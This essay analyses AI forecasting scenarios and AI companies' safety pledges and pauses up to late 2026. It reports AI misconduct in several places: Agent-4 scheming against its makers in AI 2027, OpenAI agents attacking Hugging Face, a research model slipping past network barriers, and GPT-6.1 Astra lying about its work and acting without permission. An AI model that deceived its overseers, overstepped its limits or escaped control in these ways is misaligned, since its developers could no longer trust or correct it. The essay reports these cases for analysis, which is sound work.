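A scenario writer who wants to turn a capability forecast into a decision has to settle who knows about the new capability, what options they think they have, and what drawbacks they expect each option to have. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an unreleased model in February 2027 that is almost as good at hacking as the best people and can run as thousands of copies. The company shows it to the US government because only the executive branch could stop the project, and might find out about it anyway. Defence officials think the model offers a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. A staffer gives the president options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers from the technology industry warn him against nationalisation, so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

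The model's hacking ability doesn't determine that result, since a president with different advisers could watch the same demonstration and take over the company. Unlike someone who predicts only that "the government will get more involved", a scenario writer has to say who advises the president, so readers can object to that choice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, calls this kind of testing "scenario scrutiny". In an example he gave Lawfare in August 2026, the United States and China agree to slow down but keep building data centres for several years, and then the agreement collapses. The race resumes with perhaps a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that this would make AI research ten times as fast, so a takeoff that would once have taken a year would take about five weeks. His team therefore added a fail-safe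 to its own plan, under which the new data centres would be destroyed if the deal broke down.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen as written. Suppose a scenario depends on five choices: a company keeps its best model in-house, a president declines to nationalise it, a rival state steals it, an employee leaks a warning, and a committee votes to carry on. If each choice has a 70 percent chance of going as written, regardless of the earlier choices, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent.

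If a scenario depends on five independent choices, and the writer has a 70 percent chance of getting each one right, the whole story has a 17 percent chance of being right. It may still be the best single guess. If each choice has only two options, there are 32 possible stories, and the next most likely ones have a probability of 7 percent each. The writer also has an 84 percent chance of getting at least three of the five choices right, so a good scenario will often be right about most choices and wrong about the ending. If the choices had a common cause, such as a single frightened president who might explain several of them, the whole story would be more likely than 17 percent.

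The same arithmetic applies to plans. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan needs to meet. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be about 6 percent. Backups improve the odds. If either of two independent safeguards would be enough, and each has a 70 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 91 percent.

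### Alternatives to a single story

In 2022 the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", or answering strategic questions about advanced AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. This avoids having to guess what governments, companies and training methods will look like in 20 years. Karnofsky also thought early arrival deserved special attention because it would leave the least time to react. Repeating the exercise every few years would show how the answers change. He conceded, however, that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures.

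Holden Karnofsky's nearcast concerned an imaginary company, Magma, that could build transformative AI within about a year. He assumed that Magma could delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without being overtaken by a less careful competitor, either because it was far ahead or because its closest rivals were just as cautious. Today's leading companies are much too close together for any of them to have such a lead, so a delay that long would now depend on their rivals being just as cautious.

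Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts futures by how much political will there is to prevent a disaster. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) matches each level of will with the time it would allow for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
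| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, by spending its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little interest in safety | Very little |

*The current bottleneck is political will* gives Greenblatt's tentative estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, which are about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. On those figures, making Plan A 10 percentage points more likely and Plan D 10 points less likely would lower the overall risk by 3.8 points. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how much a forecast of AI takeover can depend on assumptions about politics.

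Readers can learn from this way of sorting futures what to do in each world, but not which world to expect. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has a similar purpose. It sets out five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can look for policies that work in all of them.

### The decisions in AI 2027

OpenBrain's most important choice is its early decision to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research. It wants to beat both China and its American competitors, and every gain in research speed helps it make the next one. In January 2027 it keeps its new model, Agent-2, in-house. The official reason is caution, because the model could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, but the company also wants to focus on its own research. In July its American rivals catch up with where it was in January and press for rules to slow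 it down. OpenBrain cares about safety and secrecy, but it puts its lead first and responds by releasing a cheap version of its next model that outclasses theirs.

The US government mostly reacts to shocks. After China steals Agent-2, the president puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. By August officials have contingency plans to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain and to bomb Chinese ones. They set up a joint committee to oversee OpenBrain only in October, after a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that its latest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. They also consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back down when employees protest, much as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

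The Chinese leadership starts from a weaker position. In mid-2026 it begins to merge the country's AI researchers into a group led by DeepCent, because China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, too little to split up. It then has to decide when to steal OpenBrain's model. It will probably get only one chance, since OpenBrain will tighten security afterwards. Waiting would get it a stronger model, but OpenBrain might improve its security first. Later, when China is falling behind, its leadership wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show little interest.

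The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when the oversight committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. The case against the model is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The technology, evidence and incentives are the same in both, and switching two members' votes would turn one result into the other.

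The vote also determines what the committee learns next. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The copies contradict one another under questioning, which gives the company the proof it needs to shut the model down. If the committee votes to carry on, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear and nobody finds the proof. Either way, the majority would feel that it had been right. This may be the scenario's most useful idea for a forecaster, because it suggests that a narrow decision could quickly become a settled belief.

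The two endings also contain a prediction about diplomacy. If the committee carries on, a frightened Chinese leader offers major concessions for a pause, and the president refuses because America is winning. If the committee slows down, the two countries' models are equally capable by December 2027, though OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. Even then, the governments don't reach a deal at first, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the other to comply.

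In the race ending, AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, a small group of executives and officials controls a superintelligence. The writers drafted the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and they needed several attempts to get from the same starting point to an outcome in which people stay in control. They also thought it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no vote.

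### Aschenbrenner's government project

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), another former OpenAI researcher, argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence and that the national security establishment would get involved as the race intensified. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

He reasons directly that if the technology is decisive for national security, the state will take charge of it. This leaves out that a government can want control without wanting to run a laboratory. In *AI 2027*, the president also comes to believe that AI is decisive, but he finds it easier to work through a contractor than to replace one.

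The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* observes that Aschenbrenner both calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI and expects one. That makes his forecast harder to interpret, because people tend to overestimate the chance of things they campaign for. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial interest in persuading people that AGI was near, though not obviously in the government taking it over.

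### A recommendation, and scenarios from an interested party

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments do what the writers think they should. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 but comes in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that careful interventions should spread development over many years instead of one.

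*AI 2040* uses Greenblatt's letters to label the United States' options. Under Plan D, the United States races. Under Plan C, it slows down by a few months while staying ahead of China, and under Plan B it also holds China back, with measures ranging from export controls to military strikes. Plan S shuts everything down. *AI 2040* favours Plan A, a deal under which all new AI training takes place in data centres that foreign inspectors can enter and whose research is public. Everyone could then see whether anyone was cheating, and companies in more countries could catch up, which would keep power from concentrating in one place.

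The fair test of this scenario is whether its plan would work if governments followed it, not whether they do follow it. That still depends on predictions about people. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement feared that openness would spread an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centres pointless. Others replied that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, and that the plan deliberately slows such progress. One added that in secret joint laboratories, both governments would learn the algorithm and could run it without telling each other.

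Kokotajlo already regrets having nothing important happen in the story until Washington and Beijing make a deal. He now thinks serious US regulation would probably come first and make a deal easier to get. The September 2026 calls for American companies to slow down, which came a month after he said this, fit his revised view better than the original story.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, presents two much shorter scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from copying American models and promotes its own AI abroad. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it does not do these things, and China is only a few months behind. The scenarios differ mainly in whether officials adopt the policies Anthropic is asking for. Those policies would also restrict Anthropic's competitors, and the company would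 profit from some of them even if its account of the danger were wrong.

Anthropic's account may be true, but it has gaps. Anthropic argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models without proper precautions. A large American lead would reduce that pressure, but American companies would still compete with each other. Anthropic also expects a large lead to improve the prospects for safety talks with China, but in *AI 2027*, American leaders who are ahead see no reason to negotiate. Both could be right, since a lead might make China more willing to talk and the United States less so.

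### Scoring the actors

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the first detailed grading of *AI 2027*, was done by the scenario's own writers. It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, and others were about test scores and revenue, so the 65 percent figure measures progress in technology and business and hardly measures how well the scenario predicted the actors' decisions.

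The method used to check the scenario also suits technology better than actors' decisions. It involves comparing the scenario with events, estimating how fast reality is moving relative to it, and shifting the remaining dates. Shifting dates can account for a test score that arrives late, but not for a government that makes a different choice from the one in the scenario.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) focuses more on actors. Its forecasters contributed to the original timeline forecast, so they are not complete outsiders, though they were its most conservative contributors. The next table combines the two reviews with later events.

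| Choice in *AI 2027* | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies trail the leader by 3–9 months | A lead of 0–2 months in early 2026; two companies close together in November | Wrong |
| The leader keeps its best model in-house (January 2027) | Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 but announced it | Partly right, and early |
| The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leader (late 2026) | A large contract in 2025, then a public fight | Partly right |
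| China starts merging its AI research (mid-2026) | No public sign of a merger | Probably wrong |
| An open model matches the leader's previous public model (early 2026) | Open models stayed within months of the best closed ones | Broadly right |

The first error matters most because many other choices depend on the size of the lead. OpenBrain's committee worries about China when it considers a pause, since no American rival is close. A real company with a lead of a month or two would also have to worry about American rivals overtaking it. Greenblatt's Plan C has the same problem, because it depends on a company having a lead of two to nine months to use up. One reader objected that AI Futures Project had not named the company with the 0–2 month lead, and that different companies were ahead in different areas. AI Futures Project still applied its own correction in *What Happens When Superhuman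 AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month.

The gap still looked small in late 2026. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the two models roughly tied on an index from Epoch AI. These rankings cover only released models, so the gap between the companies' internal systems could be larger.

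The scenario's forecast that companies would hold back their best systems has held up, but hardly anyone outside was supposed to know about those systems, and that part has not. FutureSearch says Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos matches the scenario. The withholding does match, and it came nine months early. But OpenBrain tells only a small circle what Agent-2 can do, while Anthropic described Mythos publicly and gave about 40 organisations access so that they could repair their software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. By November, though, the internal models that worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than anything the two companies had released.

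Government contracts are the clearest case of a scenario making a correct prediction but missing the most important development, which was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, more than a year before the date of the corresponding passage in *AI 2027*, which FutureSearch misdates to early 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and a federal judge blocked the designation. OpenAI accepted the terms and expanded its own contract. By December, Reuters listed Anthropic among six companies that had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

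FutureSearch compares the blacklisting with a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. This gives the scenario too much credit, because removing suspected leakers from a favoured contractor is quite different from trying to ban a contractor for its principles. The scenario's mistake about contracts may well follow from its mistake about OpenBrain's lead. Its president depends on a single company and so protects it, whereas a real president with several comparable companies to choose from could punish one and still rely on the others.

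FutureSearch also lowered its estimate of China's importance in April because it had seen so little of China. A secret project would be hard to see, which weakens that inference. But Chinese companies were still training separate models in 2026, and Anthropic says they kept up partly by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American models. If so, they have been getting much of the benefit that stealing a model would have given them. Anthropic sells the models in question, so it is not a neutral source. *AI 2027* did forecast the size of the gap well. It put China's best company about six months behind in mid-2026, and Kokotajlo gave the same figure in August.

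Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download, to fade as companies guarded their methods. This prediction about incentives has failed so far. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The gap varies by task, and in October Epoch AI had estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. In May Anthropic thought Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models to themselves, so the prediction could still come true later than expected.

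The rest of Aschenbrenner's record is also better on technology than on politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that most of the essay's claims about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026. Most of its political proposals had not been carried out: the leading laboratories had not merged, the government had not used its emergency production powers for an AGI project, and export controls had loosened. Many of these proposals were things Aschenbrenner wanted, so it is harsh to judge what he expected by them. His actual forecast, a government project by 2027 or 2028, could still come true.

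Nobody can yet grade the most interesting predictions in *AI 2027*, including the theft of a model in February 2027, the committee vote in October and the American refusal to pause. Calendar dates may be the wrong test for these. The vote is a prediction about what leaders will do once an AI system outperforms every human AI researcher and shows signs of deception. If that happens in 2029, graders should judge the decision then and count the two-year delay only against the technology forecast. The wait may be shorter, since the AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

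Another problem is that graders choose which parts of a long story to compare with the news. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, credits it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting the rise of coding agents and "something like the fight over Fable". With wording as loose as "something like", many misses could be counted as matches. Before the next round of events, graders could list every decision in a scenario, agree on what counts as a match, and have people unconnected to the writers do the scoring.

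### Do the actors read the scenarios?

Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. Reading it did not make Vance trust the companies that later asked for regulation. He could still have taken something else from the story, such as the fear of losing to China that it also encourages.

The evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay had influence is somewhat stronger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, says the essay brought the idea into the mainstream. A US congressional commission on China formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. But Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, so the commission might have recommended it without him, and much more would have to happen before such a project existed.

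*AI 2040* appeared less than three weeks before *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which staff ask for tools that the scenario's plan would need. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found the statement very encouraging because employees were in effect rejecting Plan D. The timing is poor evidence that his scenario persuaded them, because according to Curran, attitudes in the laboratories had already begun to shift in June. Semafor reports that supporters of faster development dismissed the scenario's premise about how dangerous superintelligence is.

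The scenario's effect on other forecasters is easier to trace. FutureSearch moved its forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers from 2032 to 2031, and said the scenario's early successes made its later parts more likely. That inference is reasonable only where the early and later predictions rest on the same assumption. Mythos became very good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, which supported the scenario's account of how AI abilities develop but gave very little evidence about whether a president would refuse a treaty.

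*AI 2027* states that it is not an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and that its writers hope the story does not come true. If a committee member votes to slow down because they read it, the race ending will be counted as a failed prediction, even though the scenario helped prevent it.

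## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

*AI 2027* imagines how a company would act if it had a dangerous model and a rival close behind. By December 2026, several real companies had been in roughly that position, after years of promising how they would behave in it. Most models of AI races rest on the idea that a developer gives up restraint that puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals do not share it, and these companies' record is a test of that idea.

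Some kept promises don't count against this idea, because they required no sacrifice or helped to sell the product. A company that fears theft or lawsuits will also take some care regardless of what its rivals do. The informative cases are those in which restraint required a sacrifice from the company and mainly protected other people.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two researchers independently scored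 every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with the whole team.

The 16 companies met an average of 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent.

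The scores are imperfect evidence that companies keep the promises that help sales and neglect the ones that only cost money. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models at all. Other scores were lenient. Meta got credit for protecting children because of a partnership with the organisation Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. None of the eight commitments is to slow down or to hold back a model, so even a perfect score would be poor evidence of restraint under pressure.

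At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, AI companies pledged to define intolerable levels of risk and, if they could not keep a system below them, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Sixteen companies signed originally and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All 20 also promised to publish their policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

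*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted all its competitors' best practices would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

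The wording of the policies matters more to a forecaster than their grades. Most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who would have the final say. Several measure their own systems' risk relative to what competitors are doing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They graded documents rather than conduct, and a company with a weak policy could still act well in a crisis.

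The newest review of such policies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI and that several of the graders share its concerns. This is a reason to discount the grades, but it casts much less doubt on the finding about pause pledges, since anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones.

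### Promises with conditions attached

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do before it builds or releases a model that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models with "High" capabilities need safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capabilities also need them during development. A model has a "Critical" capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for such a model, it must "halt further development".

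In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

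The argument for the clause rests on marginal risk, the harm that one more system adds to what is already possible. Suppose OpenAI's filters would stop 100 attacks a year. If 90 of the attackers could switch to a rival's unfiltered model, the filters would prevent only 10 attacks while annoying just as many honest customers. The argument is much weaker for a system that might escape human control, because a second badly controlled system adds its own chance of escaping.

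Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared. If every company adopted it, the least careful one would set the standard and the others could lower their safeguards to just above that level, much as the most reckless player determines the risk in Polborn's model. The clause has some merit as a deterrent, since a company gains less by dropping its safeguards if OpenAI can respond in kind. But OpenAI would then punish a careless rival by putting the public in more danger.

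Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI in promising to act alone. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), its Responsible Scaling Policy required extra protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not provide them at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

The policy faced a small test in February 2025, when staff warned that the soon-to-be-released Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have reached that level. Rivals were preparing releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. They took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than feared, so Anthropic released it. Amodei later called the decision painful, but the delay was short, and it is still unknown what Anthropic would have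 done if the tests had confirmed the staff's concern.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute calls the third version of the policy a "walk-back" and wants it reversed. By June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. A report summarised by Fudan University makes the usual case for such a condition, which is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. A pause would therefore have to cover leading laboratories in several countries, and they would need a way to verify it. Amodei has also cited the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first as objections to a pause.

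This is the best evidence in the record that developers drop restraint their rivals do not share. A company that had made caution part of its identity gave up its most demanding promise, then defended a version that depends on what its competitors do. Formal modelling gives this defence some support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lone pause achieves nothing if an equally advanced rival keeps racing, though in Gan's it still removes some of the danger.

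But in the same month, Anthropic refused contract terms from the Pentagon that OpenAI accepted. Competition alone cannot explain both decisions. A possible explanation is that a pause is meant to make the world safer, which a company may be unable to do alone, whereas it can refuse to take part in something it objects to regardless of what others do. Anthropic's refusal was also narrow. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all abandoned earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

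### Holding back Mythos

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. For the next four months it held back its best model, Claude Mythos, because the model was skilled at hacking. Only selected organisations could use it before a safeguarded counterpart went on general sale in June. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear gain in its ability to find them.

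According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic gave up more through restraint than any other AI company has so far, and none of its rivals had agreed to do anything similar. By April, Anthropic had delayed a model for safety, even though a forecaster could have concluded from its new policy in February that it no longer would.

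Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general sale between April and June, but not that it had been ready in February. The estimate of the lost lead comes from the person with the most reason to exaggerate it. Anthropic's gains from the restriction included attention and the gratitude of organisations with software to protect. Even so, four months without general sales of its best product is a strange choice for a company that cares only about staying ahead. The restriction was not fully effective, since an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day of the announcement.

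### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

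The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, and it did stop much of the work. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company's rules required stronger safeguards before the suspended work could resume. This is a rare case in which a forecaster could have predicted a costly act from a published promise. The promise was less useful for predicting how long the halt would last, because OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough. Within about five weeks of concluding that Astra might have Critical capabilities, OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of users. It had also announced plans to rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

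OpenAI gave no overall figure for the cost of the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to research. It also reports that extra monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Liu (2026) writes that Altman expected the pause to delay later releases but not the next one.

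OpenAI added precautions at a bad time for its business. Its revenue had grown by 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion and Anthropic had reported quarterly revenue of more than $11.5 billion. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the weaker team is the one that cuts its precautions, but OpenAI did the opposite while it was behind, at least in revenue.

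OpenAI stopped partly out of self-interest, even while its rivals carried on. A second accidental attack by its agents could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers.

Some people Liu quotes wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, one that outsiders could not distinguish from a genuine safety pause. OpenAI's disclosures count against this, because a company looking for an excuse would be unlikely to tell the public that its agents had attacked someone. But the concern that outsiders cannot verify the reason for a pause is fair. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who played the AI in the *AI 2027* exercise, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

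A month later, on 20 September, a research model in training got around OpenAI's network barriers by using a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since cut training off from the live internet and built a control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI later said it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна, which gives no figure for the loss.

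Soon afterwards, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. By his account, this was ordinary quality control, which a company has reason to practise under competition. Cancelling the release still left Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with a clear edge until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

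Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before OpenAI's next model came out. Anthropic had never agreed to the suggestion, so it broke no promise. But it used the advantage its rival's caution had given it, rather than showing the reciprocity that sustains restraint in repeated games.

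### The September essay and what followed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step and left everything that would limit its speed to joint action. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet.

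Amodei's rivals supported his call to different degrees. Altman agreed on the need to pace development, promised evaluators with the same access, and said companies need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms "to make this more than just talk". Hassabis also backed a slower pace.

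Altman also ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given concerns about safety. The company may not have expected to list that year anyway, since its finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027.

AI companies continued to release new models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that had alarmed Amodei. None of these releases clearly broke a promise, because pacing as Amodei defined it allows training to continue and none of the leaders had named a speed. Their endorsements of pacing were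 compatible with almost any release schedule, so they do not help predict one.

The companies made some progress on the first step. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, beginning before the essay appeared. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic let them publish this unwelcome result but, according to Tech Trenches, redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept the promise of employee-like access, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint body to set safety standards from early 2027.

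### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse.

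Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, Anthropic would delay its own training by 14 to 21 days for each day that dangerous capabilities were postponed.

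A large gap of this kind is plausible and consistent with the race models, because rivals keep working and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. But the estimate does not cover everything the delay might achieve. Preventing the theft of the next model through better security, for example, could matter far more than two or three days.

As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei describes this as an experiment. He wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from speeding up out of control.

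A two-week delay matters at the current pace, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within 48 days of each other. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait longer than those 48 days, so he was willing to accept a much longer delay if his competitors had to accept it too. A company that valued caution but feared falling behind would behave this way, but so would one that only wanted to look careful without giving up much.

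### What each act cost, and who could check it

The most cynical explanation is that Anthropic was trying to sell shares. Tech Trenches observes that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic launched products so often that year, and spent so much of it preparing to go public, that nearly any announcement would have come close to one or the other.

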